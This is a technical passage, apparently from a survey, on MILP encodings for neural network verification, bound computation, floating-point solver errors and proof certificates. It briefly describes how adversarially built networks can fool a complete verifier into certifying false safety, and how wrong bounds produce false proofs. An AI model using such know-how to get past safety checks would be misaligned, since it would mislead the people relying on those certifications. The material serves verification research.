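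FLARE also has gaps. A failed proof attempt doesn't show that two formulations differ. Its definition of equivalence requires every feasible solution, even a poor one, to have a counterpart, so it can reject a reformulation that usefully narrows the set of feasible solutions. The proof is also only about the Lean translation, which a language model wrote. A doctoral student checked all 109 translations in the benchmark line by line and found no errors, but a user with a new problem would need a similar review.

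Another approach compares the structure of two formulations. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* draws each one as a graph of variables and constraints and tests whether the graphs are the same apart from their labels. This avoids solving the problem, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that structural comparisons can reject equivalent formulations that use different auxiliary variables. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) certifies several relations between two formulations separately, without an overall verdict, and leaves some undecided where necessary.

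### When there is no reference

All of these methods compare a formulation with a trusted one. A user who has only a description of the problem in words has no trusted formulation.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compare the mathematical and code versions of a problem, both written by a language model. They use an SMT solver, which decides with exact arithmetic whether a set of conditions has a solution, to search for a decision that one version allows and the other forbids. If no such decision exists in either direction, and the objectives rank all decisions the same way, the versions match for that set of data. Of the 9,772 pairs that the solver showed either to match or to differ, 1,905 (19%) differed.

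The full repair procedure rebuilds one version from the other, has a language model revise some of the programs, and selects among the results. It raised the share of matching outputs from 43.2% to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of the outputs had the right answer. Even allowing for faulty reference answers, in many cases the mathematics and the code matched each other but described the wrong problem.

Li and Hai test a program against the numbers in the description. For example, raising the aircraft's payload limit can never lower the best score, so a program in which it does must be wrong. Their tests flagged none of the 326 correct formulations, but without a reference they also caught none of the omitted constraints. If the payload limit is missing from the program, raising it changes nothing, but it also changes nothing in a correct program when something else restricts the load. A cruder test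 that flags every program whose best score barely changes caught 86.8% of the omissions, but also flagged 54.9% of the correct formulations.

A second language model can check the program against the problem description. In Li and Hai's trial, a vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 105 of 108 planted errors and wrongly flagged 7 of 60 correct formulations. The model doesn't prove its answers, so a person still has to check each constraint it flags against the description.

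## How does a neural network become a mixed-integer program?

A neural network verifier builds its mixed-integer program automatically, without a person or a language model writing it out. It reads the trained weights from a file and applies the same few rules to every unit in the network, so researchers need to prove the rules correct only once. For the most common kind of unit, the proof takes a few lines. But the rules require a lower and an upper bound for each unit, which the verifier has to compute first, and one wrong bound can lead it to report that an unsafe network is safe.

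### Four constraints for one unit

A unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, s = w·x + b, called the pre-activation. It then passes s through an activation function, most commonly the ReLU, z = max(0, s), which outputs s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. The equation for s is already a linear constraint. The ReLU isn't linear because its graph bends at zero, but the graph has only two straight pieces, and a 0-1 variable can indicate which one applies.

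Suppose s always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a 0-1 variable d and four constraints:

z ≥ 0
z ≥ s
z ≤ u·d
z ≤ s − l(1 − d)

The last two are big-M constraints, linear constraints that a 0-1 variable switches on or off using a large constant. Setting d to 0 switches on the third constraint, which forces z down to 0, and setting d to 1 switches on the fourth, which forces z down to s.

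The encoding is exact if it allows every correct pair of s and z and no others. Gokavarapu (2025) proves both conditions in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*.

The constraints allow only the correct output, whichever value d takes. If d = 0, then z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 give z = 0, and z ≥ s then gives s ≤ 0, so 0 is the correct output. If d = 1, then z ≤ s and z ≥ s give z = s, and z ≥ 0 then gives s ≥ 0, so s is the correct output.

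The constraints allow every correct ReLU output. Take any s between l and u. If s ≤ 0, choose d = 0 and z = 0. Only the fourth constraint could fail, and it becomes 0 ≤ s − l, which holds because s is at least l. If s > 0, choose d = 1 and z = s. Only the third constraint could fail, and it becomes s ≤ u, which also holds.

Only the second half of the proof uses the bounds, so a wrong l or u in these constraints can remove true outputs but cannot add false ones. If it removes any, the exact reformulation becomes a restriction. By the direction rule, any counterexample the solver finds is still real, but a proof of safety may be invalid.

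### How a wrong bound proves a false claim

Suppose a unit's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so its output can reach 2, but the verifier has wrongly calculated the upper bound on the pre-activation as u = 1.

| Pre-activation s | True output | Output the encoding allows |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 2 | 2 | None |

At s = 1.5, d = 0 would require s ≤ 0, and d = 1 would require z to be both 1.5 and at most 1. Neither is possible, so the constraints exclude every input with s above 1. The solver reports a maximum output of 1, with a proof of optimality. If the user asks whether the output can exceed 1.5, the solver reports "no solution", and the verifier records a proof that z is at most 1.5.

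Nothing in the run looks wrong, and a certificate of the solver's steps would pass. Running the solver's best input, s = 1, through the network doesn't reveal the error either, because the network does output 1 for that input.

In a larger network, a wrong bound on one hidden unit removes from the problem every input that pushes the unit past that bound, whatever property is being tested. If every allowed input exceeds the bound, the problem has no solutions and the verifier will report any property as proved, even a false one.

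Running sampled inputs through the network and comparing the values with the bounds would catch the error above as soon as a sample had s above 1, but it can miss subtler faults. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library that the leading verifier α,β-CROWN builds on. All passed the checks against sampled inputs. A further test shrank the set of inputs to a single point, where a lower bound on the network's margin (how far the right answer leads) cannot exceed the margin itself. In one of the library's modes, 23 bounds exceeded it.

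### Where the bounds come from

A small example shows the three usual methods. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let two ReLU units feed a third:

s₁ = x, z₁ = max(0, s₁)
s₂ = 2x − 1, z₂ = max(0, s₂)
s₃ = z₁ − z₂, z₃ = max(0, s₃)

The first two units are easy to bound, with s₁ between −1 and 1 and s₂ between −3 and 1. The verifier now needs bounds on s₃.

*Interval arithmetic* combines the worst cases of the inputs. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 1, so s₃ lies between −1 and 1. This takes almost no time but ignores that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same x.

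*Linear relaxation* lets each d take any value from 0 to 1. The allowed pairs of s and z then fill a triangle, with the ReLU as its two lower sides and this line on top:

z ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l)

Gokavarapu shows that this triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU between l and u. For the two units here, the line gives z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. A linear solver then finds that s₃ lies between −0.5 and 0.75.

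A smaller MILP keeps the 0-1 variables but covers only the part of the network that feeds the unit. It gives the true range, 0 to 0.5.

| Method | Bounds on s₃ | What they show about the third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 | Could be on or off |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 to 0.75 | Could be on or off |
| Smaller MILP | 0 to 0.5 | Never cuts off its input, so z₃ = s₃ |

All three are valid because each method looks for extremes over a set that includes every value the unit can take. If a verifier runs out of time on the smaller MILP, it can still use the upper bound proved so far. It must not use the best value found so far, because that value may be too low, which would repeat the error in the last example.

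Verifiers usually calculate bounds layer by layer. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives the standard argument by induction: if the bounds on all earlier layers hold for every allowed input, the bounds calculated from them hold too. A mistake in an early layer can therefore make the bounds on all later layers wrong. Bounds are also valid only for the inputs they were calculated for. For example, s₂ never exceeds 0 when x is at most 0.5, but a verifier that reused this bound for x up to 1 would be wrong. *FocusBranch* notes that its own bounds for one part of the input space need not hold in the rest.

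Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers should issue a certificate for each bound they tighten. For s₃ ≤ 0.75, it could consist of three inequalities and their weights: all of z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, a quarter of z₂ ≥ 2x − 1, and three quarters of z₂ ≥ 0. Combining them gives

z₁ − z₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75.

The x cancels, and anybody can check the sum with exact fractions, without trusting the program that found the weights. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) instead checks the general rules a verifier uses to calculate its bounds. It represents every network up to a chosen size with one symbolic network, and uses an SMT solver to check whether a rule can fail on it.

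### What tighter bounds buy

In the example, the smaller MILP showed that z₃ = s₃ for every allowed input. A unit like this is *stable*, and the verifier can replace its ReLU with an equation that needs no 0-1 variable. A unit whose upper bound is zero or less is also stable, with z = 0.

This makes real problems much smaller. Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers against small changes to each image. In a network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only 312 were unstable per image. The number of unstable units also predicted running time better than network size did. Two networks had the same 4,804-unit design but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable units and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

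If a wrong bound leads the verifier to set z = 0 for a unit that can switch on, the encoded network computes a different function from the original, so even a counterexample may be false.

Loose bounds, by contrast, are harmless to the verdict as long as they are valid. The exactness proof works just as well with l = −1000 and u = 1000 as with −1 and 1. But the triangle becomes much larger: at s = 0, where the true output is 0, it allows outputs up to 500 instead of 0.5. With such poor ceilings, branch and bound has to split far more often. (Very large constants also magnify rounding errors.)

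When Tjeng and colleagues calculated the bounds for all possible images instead of only those close to the test image, the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the number of subproblems rose from about 2 to 650. Their verifier therefore starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for units that still look unstable.

### Stronger encodings of the same unit

The triangle is the best convex relaxation for a unit if all we know is the range of s. But s is a sum of several inputs, and their individual values carry more information.

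*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with s = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and both inputs between 0 and 1, so that l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, s is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the relaxed big-M encoding also allows an output of 0.25, with d = 0.5. The tightest convex relaxation allows only the true output there, because the point is a corner of the input square and so can't be an average of other inputs.

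Their stronger encoding removes the error with extra constraints. Suppose for simplicity that the weights are positive and that each input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. For every subset I of the inputs, they add

z ≤ Σ(i in I) wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − d)) + (b + Σ(i not in I) wᵢUᵢ)·d.

In the example, the subset containing only x₂ gives z ≤ x₂ − 0.5d. At x₂ = 0, this forces both d and z to 0, as it should. The constraint also removes no correct output, because it requires 0 ≤ x₂ when d = 0 and x₁ ≤ 1 when d = 1, and both always hold.

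A unit with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ such subsets, too many to write out a constraint for each. Anderson and colleagues start with the big-M encoding, which corresponds to the empty and full subsets, and add constraints for other subsets only when the current relaxed solution violates them. They can find the most violated constraint quickly because they can decide separately whether each input belongs in the subset. Constraints that a solver adds this way, to exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones, are called cuts.

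They compared the encodings on 100 robustness questions about a small digit classifier, with a limit of 30 minutes each. With their cuts, the solver took 174 seconds on average. Big-M with the Gurobi solver's standard cuts averaged 1,233 seconds and failed to finish on 79 questions. A third encoding, which is just as tight but gives every unit its own copy of its inputs, averaged 890 seconds.

On a larger network, they compared only the upper bounds computed before any splitting, where a bound below zero would prove robustness. Plain big-M gave a bound of 302 in 3 seconds, their cuts gave 255 in 8 seconds, and Gurobi's own cuts gave 247 in 613 seconds. The version with copied inputs didn't produce a bound within half an hour. So the new cuts were efficient, but describing each unit tightly on its own still gave bounds far too high to prove robustness.

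All these encodings are exact, so the choice between them affects only the running time. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extends the approach to units whose output jumps between levels, as in networks that store values in a few bits. A MILP can't represent a jump exactly, so the paper's encoding allows the output from either side at the jump. This makes the encoding a slight relaxation, and a counterexample that sits exactly on a jump needs to be replayed through the network to confirm it.

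### Activations with no straight pieces

Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are smooth curves that no finite number of straight pieces can match exactly. A verifier can still prove properties of networks that use them if it bounds each curve from above and below.

Take tanh for s between 0 and 2. The straight line between the curve's endpoints is about 0.482s, and the curve bulges above it by at most 0.283. If an encoding set z equal to the line, it would understate the output almost everywhere, and a solver could prove false upper limits. A sound encoding is

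0.482s ≤ z ≤ 0.482s + 0.283.

The error needs a bound on each side. Here the lower error is zero because the curve never drops below the line.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses even simpler enclosures. A sigmoid always increases, so for inputs between 0 and 1 its output lies between its values at the endpoints, 0.5 and 0.731. This encoding is sound but not complete.

More pieces give a closer fit but also more 0-1 variables. According to *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022), most verifiers use one line above the curve and one below because this is most efficient. If the fit is too loose, they can split the range. Splitting the tanh range at s = 1 reduces the largest gap from 0.283 to 0.082. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) uses such splits in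 its branch and bound. For a GELU whose input can have either sign, it uses the line through the endpoints as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound.

In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) study networks in which every unit learns its own curve. They replace each curve with straight pieces and add a variable to the MILP for the remaining error, whose size is at most e, the largest gap between the curve and its pieces. They also prove that a unit's output error is at most its own e plus its input error times the curve's steepest slope. Applying this layer by layer bounds the whole network's error by a weighted sum of all the e's, and the weights show which units should get more pieces.

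However, their program measured each e on a grid of 1,000 points, and e could be larger between those points. The paper derives a correction for this, but they didn't implement it because it looked negligible in the cases they inspected by hand. It probably is negligible, but the margin rule needs a bound that holds for every input, so the output ranges from these experiments aren't strictly proved, even though the theorem behind them is correct.

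### How current verifiers combine the methods

According to Ladner and colleagues, the leading verifiers of 2025 and 2026 get their fast bounds from *bound propagation*, which runs on a graphics processor and avoids solving a linear program. The method replaces each unit with two lines, one above and one below, and works backwards from the output until the bounds depend only on the network's inputs.

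For an unstable ReLU, the line z ≥ αs is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. In the three-unit example, using it for z₂ gives

s₃ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1).

Over the allowed inputs, the right-hand side is at most 1 if α = 0, at most 3 if α = 1, and at most 0.75 if α = 0.25. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a good one with the same heuristic methods that train networks, as α,β-CROWN does with the α in its name. A poor search only makes the bound looser.

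If the bound is still too loose, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit off and one with it on. Suppose it splits on the second unit. When that unit is off, x is at most 0.5, the triangle for the first unit shrinks, and s₃ is at most 0.5. When it is on, x is at least 0.5, both units are stable, and s₃ = 1 − x, which is again at most 0.5. This single split gives the exact maximum of 0.5. The β in the tool's name refers to how it includes the conditions from such splits in the propagation.

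Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that bound-propagation tools are 100 to 1,000 times faster than a standard solver. But they found hard questions on which these tools ran out of time and a MILP solver succeeded quickly, sometimes without splitting, because its cuts capture relations between units in different layers. They therefore run both at once, using a MILP solver with branching turned off to generate cuts on the CPU while the GPU propagates bounds and splits. α,β-CROWN includes this method. When it solves the full MILP for a smaller network, it also takes the bounds l and u from bound propagation.

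Other entrants combine similar methods in different ways. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation, MILP solving and its own branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, which came third, splits the input ranges of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the conflict to avoid repeating it.

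The competition also gives an idea of what splitting adds. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties, while SuperSimple, which never splits, found 1,007 violations and proved only 544 properties. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, a quick attack seems to find most of the violations that any tool can find, and more elaborate methods, such as splitting, seem to help mainly in proving safety, where every bound must be valid.

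These tools calculate most of their bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The formulas guarantee that l and u are valid in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make l slightly too high or u slightly too low.

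## How often does the solver's own arithmetic mislead it?

Even with valid bounds and a correct encoding, a solver can make arithmetic errors. Most solvers use floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. Branch and bound discards part of the search based on a comparison, such as whether that part's upper bound is below 23, and a small rounding error can reverse the result.

### Rounding and tolerances

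The usual 64-bit format stores a number with 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, but not the next one. As a result,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0,

because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³ before it subtracts. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum gives the correct answer of 1. Small numbers have the same problem. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, note that the format can't store 0.1 exactly and that (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 doesn't equal 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

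Requiring exact equality would therefore make a solver reject correct solutions, so solvers count a constraint as satisfied if the solution violates it by no more than a small amount, called the *feasibility tolerance*. Gurobi's manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives defaults of 0.000001 for constraints and 0.00001 for whole-number requirements. On the survey aircraft, a load of 45.0000005 kilograms would pass as 45.

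The solver's tolerance hardly matters for a payload, but it can change whether the solver reports that a solution exists. The manual gives the example x + 100,000,000y = −1, with x and y both at least zero. This has no solution, because the left side can't be negative. If the solver sets y to zero, it gets x = −1 and reports no solution. If it sets x to zero, it gets y = −0.00000001, which is within the tolerance of zero, so it wrongly reports a solution.

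The tolerances are absolute, so the choice of units matters too. Gurobi tested a linear problem with a known optimum of about −4,497 by multiplying its variables by random factors, which is like switching from grams to tonnes and leaves the problem mathematically equivalent. The solver still found the optimum with factors of up to a thousand and up to ten million, though with more and more warnings. With factors of up to a hundred million, it stopped almost immediately and reported "Infeasible or unbounded model".

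### The big-M leak

Tolerances do the most damage in big-M constraints, which verifiers use to encode each ReLU. In the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000·d, where x is at least zero and d is a 0-1 variable, setting d to 0 should force x to 0. But if the solver accepts d = 0.000001 as close enough to 0, x can rise to 1. At Gurobi's default tolerance, x can reach nearly 10. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus*, the manual page for a setting meant to reduce the problem, calls this a "trickle flow".

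Suppose a verifier has only very loose bounds, l = −1,000,000 and u = 1,000,000, for a network unit whose pre-activation s is −5. The unit's true output is 0, but with d = 0.000001, the constraint z ≤ u·d allows an output of 1, and the other three constraints also hold. Later layers multiply that false output by their weights, and the solver may report a violation that no input can cause.

The best fix is to use a smaller constant. If the bounds are −1,000 and 1,000, the same value of d lets x differ from 0 by at most 0.001. Loose bounds are valid in exact arithmetic, as the proof of the encoding showed, but in floating-point arithmetic they let x be nonzero even when the solver treats d as 0. Where a modeller can't tighten the bounds, Gurobi suggests an indicator constraint, which states "if d = 0, then x = 0" without any large constant but is often slower.

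### False alarms and false proofs

The leak adds solutions to the problem, so it acts like a relaxation and causes false alarms. Other numerical errors remove solutions and can cause false proofs. Hoen and Gleixner classify the errors by what goes wrong at a *leaf*, a part of the problem that the solver stops splitting. In a search for the maximum violation, their four types have these effects:

| Error at a leaf | Effect | Possible wrong verdict |
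|---|---|---|
| The solver accepts a solution that really breaks a constraint | It reports a violation that doesn't exist | False alarm |
| The solver declares a part empty when it isn't | It discards possible violations | False proof |
| The solver calculates too low a ceiling for a part | It discards possible violations | False proof |
| The solver accepts a genuine solution but misses a worse violation in the same part | It understates the maximum | False proof |

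Replaying the counterexample exposes a false alarm, but the solver has stopped searching the leaf where it found the false solution, and that leaf may still contain a real violation. A verifier that answers "safe" because its only counterexample failed the replay has therefore not proved safety.

### Checking every discarded branch

Hoen and Gleixner measured how often such errors occur by running the open-source solver SCIP in its ordinary floating-point mode and rechecking its decision at every leaf with exact methods. They used two existing test sets, one of 57 problems that are easy for SCIP and one of 50 that earlier researchers picked for their numerical difficulty, such as coefficients of very different sizes. Each run had a three-hour limit, including the checks.

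| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 57 | 50 |
| Problems with no wrong decision | 55 | 25 |
| Of these, solved within the time limit | 49 | 11 |
| Leaves checked | 19,952,937 | 8,389,838 |
| Leaves with a wrong decision | 0.0002% (about 40) | 0.0054% (about 456) |

On the easy set, one problem accounted for 39 of the 40 wrong leaves, and SCIP's final answer to it was still correct. Its answer to the other affected problem was off only in the eighth decimal place.

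SCIP made no wrong decisions on 25 of the hard problems, but it ran out of time on 14 of those and might have made one later. Of the 31 hard problems it finished, 20 had at least one wrong decision.

The rate per leaf is also a poor guide to the risk, since a single wrong leaf can ruin the answer. On ALU10_7, a minimisation problem from a family of circuit-verification problems in the hard set, SCIP reported an optimum of 83. The true optimum is above 1.2 million, if the problem has a solution at all. SCIP made one wrong decision in 811 leaves, accepting a solution that slightly violated the constraints. A small violation can cause an enormous error in the objective, and adding a safety margin to the reported optimum would not have helped.

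SCIP made the opposite error on a problem called AIM-200. It reported that the problem had no solution, but there is one, with an optimum of 200. The cause was again a single leaf, out of 7,414. If AIM-200 had encoded a safety question, SCIP's answer would have been a false proof.

The order of a problem's variables and constraints can affect whether a solver gets the right answer. The instance ALU10_1 has no solution, but SCIP reported one with a value of 86. When Hoen and Gleixner shuffled the variables and constraints, SCIP correctly reported that there was no solution.

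When Hoen and Gleixner tightened the tolerance from 0.000001 to 0.000000001, SCIP accepted far fewer false solutions, though it still accepted slightly infeasible ones on some problems. It also had to search many more leaves, which takes longer and creates new chances for error. They could no longer confirm the answer to one problem that they had confirmed with the looser tolerance.

The experiment probably understates solver errors in everyday use. Hoen and Gleixner tested plain branch and bound, without cuts and with only simple preprocessing. Full solvers add many more steps, each of which can also introduce rounding errors.

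### Which set do network problems resemble?

Hoen and Gleixner didn't test any network-verification problems, so we can only judge by the features these problems share with the ones they tested. Several features suggest that network-verification problems resemble the easy set. Trained weights are usually moderate in size, and the inputs and units all have finite bounds. When those bounds are tight, the big-M constants are moderate too.

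Bounds from interval arithmetic tend to widen with every layer, so in a deep network the constants in the last layers can be thousands of times larger than those in the first. This spread of coefficients makes the hard set difficult.

The kind of problem also matters. When a network is safe, the problem "find an input that breaks the limit" has no solution. Hoen and Gleixner consider such problems particularly troubling because the solver may find a slightly infeasible solution and then discard other parts of the search because of it. Circuit verification problems are of the same kind, and several of the worst errors in their study came from the ALU problems. For a safe network, the likely error is a false alarm, but AIM-200 shows that a solver can also miss a solution that exists.

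A fair guess is that an ordinary trained network with tight bounds behaves like the easy set, and a deep network with loose bounds behaves more like the hard one.

### When somebody looks for the error

Error rates from test sets are poor evidence of how a verifier will handle a network designed to mislead it. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that such networks exist. They tested the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which is complete in theory, with the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. With all three solvers, the verifier reported in every test of their simplest design that no violating input existed, although one did.

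*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) reports that the best many people could do to check a solver's result was to run several solvers and compare. Comparing results catches accidental errors that only one solver makes, but it gives much less protection if the solvers share the same weakness, as all floating-point solvers do to some extent.

Zombori and colleagues found that adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats their attack, but they expect that others are possible. Their result matters most when the network's supplier benefits from having it certified as safe, and less when a team checks a network it trained itself.

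### Correcting a bound after the fact

The remedy that takes the least computation is to correct for the solver's rounding errors after it runs. Neumaier and Shcherbina proposed this in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* (2002), after finding that solvers could return wrong answers even when every coefficient and every value in the solution was a small whole number. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs* reproduces their example, on which many solvers failed.

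The method uses the fact that a solver's upper bound comes with a short proof. On the survey aircraft, the bound of 23.75 comes from adding 2.5 times the mount limit to 0.25 times the payload limit:

2.5(x + y) + 0.25(10x + 6y) ≤ 2.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 45, or 5x + 4y ≤ 23.75.

Now suppose that rounding turned the second multiplier into 0.249 (a far larger error than a real solver would make). The solver would report 2.5 × 5 + 0.249 × 45 = 23.705 as the ceiling. That is wrong, because the best fractional load scores 23.75. What the two constraints really prove is

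4.99x + 3.994y ≤ 23.705.

The objective exceeds the left side by 0.01x + 0.006y. There are five mounts, so neither x nor y can exceed 5, and this difference is at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Adding it gives an upper bound of 23.785, which is slightly loose but valid.

The correction has the same form for every problem. To bound c·x when Ax ≤ b and each xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, take any multipliers m that are zero or more and calculate the leftover r = c − Aᵀm. Then

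c·x = m·Ax + r·x ≤ m·b + Σᵢ max(rᵢLᵢ, rᵢUᵢ).

This holds for every nonnegative m, however badly the solver rounded it. The program only has to evaluate the right-hand side safely, either with exact fractions or with *directed rounding*, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. A similar correction can confirm that a part of the problem is empty.

Hoen and Gleixner could confirm 93.76% of the leaves in the easy set and 99.69% in the hard set without slower exact methods, mostly by using this correction. The correction fails when a variable has no finite bound, because the leftover could then be infinite. Among easy problems with such variables, the share fell to 65.18%. The big-M encoding of a network requires finite bounds for every unit, so the method suits network verification well.

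Verifiers rarely account for rounding errors in their own arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) names α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among the tools that treat their own calculations as exact. (They also treat the running network as exact, which is a separate problem.) The verifier PyRAT uses directed rounding, but only on CPUs. According to Tsao and Talbot, its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding. They add that even a verifier with safely rounded bounds may lose its guarantee when it passes the problem to a MILP solver.

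### Solving with exact fractions

A solver can also avoid rounding errors by working with fractions such as 1/10. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mode that does this. It reads the problem exactly and applies no tolerances, so a 0-1 variable must be exactly 0 or 1, which eliminates the big-M leak.

Computing with exact fractions is slow because their numerators and denominators can grow very long. SCIP therefore solves most of its linear problems in floating-point arithmetic and corrects the results to get safe bounds. It solves a linear problem exactly only when the correction fails or when the extra precision seems worth the time. When a heuristic finds an approximate solution, SCIP rounds the whole-number variables, fixes them, and solves for the remaining variables exactly.

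Hojny and colleagues compared the modes on a standard benchmark, with three runs per problem and two hours per run:

| Version of SCIP | Runs solved to optimality |
|---|---|
| Exact mode | 161 |
| Floating-point, without the features that exact mode lacks | 235 |
| Floating-point, default settings | 342 |

Exact solving reportedly takes around ten times as long as the default version, with large differences between problems. Much of the slowdown comes from missing features. For instance, the exact mode supports only one kind of cut. When both versions used the same features, exact solving took three to four times as long.

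Exact SCIP accepts only linear problems, so the verifier has to enclose a smooth activation with straight lines. Network weights can be represented exactly, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction. But exact SCIP takes the bounds l and u as given, so the verifier has to round them outward before passing them on.

### Proof logs

An exact solver can still contain programming errors. Cheung and colleagues note that modern MILP solvers easily run to several hundred thousand lines of code, which makes it very hard to prove the whole program correct. They propose that the solver instead record its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check.

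The VIPR format represents the branch-and-bound tree as a list of statements, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few rules. The rules allow adding up multiples of constraints, rounding a bound when the left side must be a whole number, introducing an assumption such as "x ≤ 0", and merging two cases that together cover every possibility.

One of their examples asks for whole numbers x and y that satisfy three constraints:

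(1) 2x + 3y ≥ 1
(2) 3x − 4y ≤ 2
(3) −x + 6y ≤ 3.

No such numbers exist. The certificate proves it by deriving the absurd statement 0 ≥ 1 in every case:

| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 ≥ 1 | (1), minus 2 times x ≤ 0 and 3 times y ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 |
| 5 | 0 ≥ 1 | 2 times y ≥ 1, minus ⅓ of (3) and ⅓ of x ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0, y ≥ 1 |
| 6 | 0 ≥ 1 | Merge lines 4 and 5 | x ≤ 0 |
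| 7 | y ≥ ¼ | ¾ of x ≥ 1, minus ¼ of (2) | x ≥ 1 |
| 8 | y ≥ 1 | Round up line 7 | x ≥ 1 |
| 9 | 0 ≥ 1 | 14/3 of line 8, minus (3) and ⅓ of (2) | x ≥ 1 |
| 10 | 0 ≥ 1 | Merge lines 6 and 9 | Nothing |

The checker does the arithmetic in exact fractions and checks that the proof's last line depends on no assumption. Nobody can replay a "no solution" verdict, but this gives outsiders a proof of it that they can inspect.

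Checking is usually quicker than solving. On the 39 easy problems that Cheung and colleagues' logging solver finished, solving and writing the log took 48 seconds on average, and checking took 11.5 seconds. File size is a bigger obstacle, and 17 of their 107 problems hit a limit of 10 gigabytes. Dividing the problem first can avoid this. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) settles a case of a mathematical conjecture. Earlier researchers had put the log of a single run for that case at more than a terabyte. The new proof splits the problem into 38 parts with a certificate for each, and checking them all took 1,970 seconds of processor time.

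A VIPR certificate covers only the problem written in its own file, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out. In SCIP 10, that is the problem after *presolve*, the stage in which the solver simplifies the problem before searching. SCIP does this in exact arithmetic too, but the certificate doesn't prove that the simplifications were valid. For problems with only 0-1 variables and whole-number data, a separate kind of certificate can prove this.

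The checker may also have faults. Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, wrote a false certificate for the problem of maximising x + y with both variables 0 or 1. It listed a solution with a value of 1 and gave 1 as the maximum, although the optimum is 2, and the standard VIPR checker accepted it. They think an established solver is unlikely to write such a certificate. They also defined the rules precisely and built a second checker from that definition, and Hojny and colleagues mention another checker that its developers have formally proved correct.

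Solvers for logical problems have produced proof logs for longer, but they have had similar faults. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in three proof checkers and five such solvers. Four of the solvers could wrongly report that a problem had no solution. The fifth wrote valid proofs, but of a different problem from the one it was given.

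## Does a proof about one version of a network cover the version that runs?

A verifier can produce a valid proof about a network other than the one that runs. After training, engineers often remove some of a network's connections to make it smaller (pruning) or store its numbers in fewer bits (quantisation). They then run it on hardware that may round differently from the verifier's. Each step slightly changes the network's outputs, raising them for some inputs and lowering them for others. Under the direction rule this is an approximation, so without more information neither a proof nor a counterexample carries over to the changed network.

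### Searching a pruned copy

Pham and colleagues use pruning to find adversarial inputs, meaning inputs close to a given image that get a different classification, for networks that are too large for a MILP solver. They prune a copy of the network and use the solver to search for adversarial inputs to the copy. They test each solution on the original network and stop as soon as one is adversarial for the original too.

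They tried this on 160 problems, each with its own small classifier of handwritten digits or clothing. They pruned each classifier in 40 ways, combining five pruning rates with three choices: whether to remove the smallest weights or random ones, whether to remove single connections or whole units, and whether to retrain afterwards. With the originals, that made 6,560 models, and the solver had five minutes for each.

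Removing the smallest individual weights worked best overall. The table shows how often the search through the pruned copy found an adversarial input faster than a direct search of the original:

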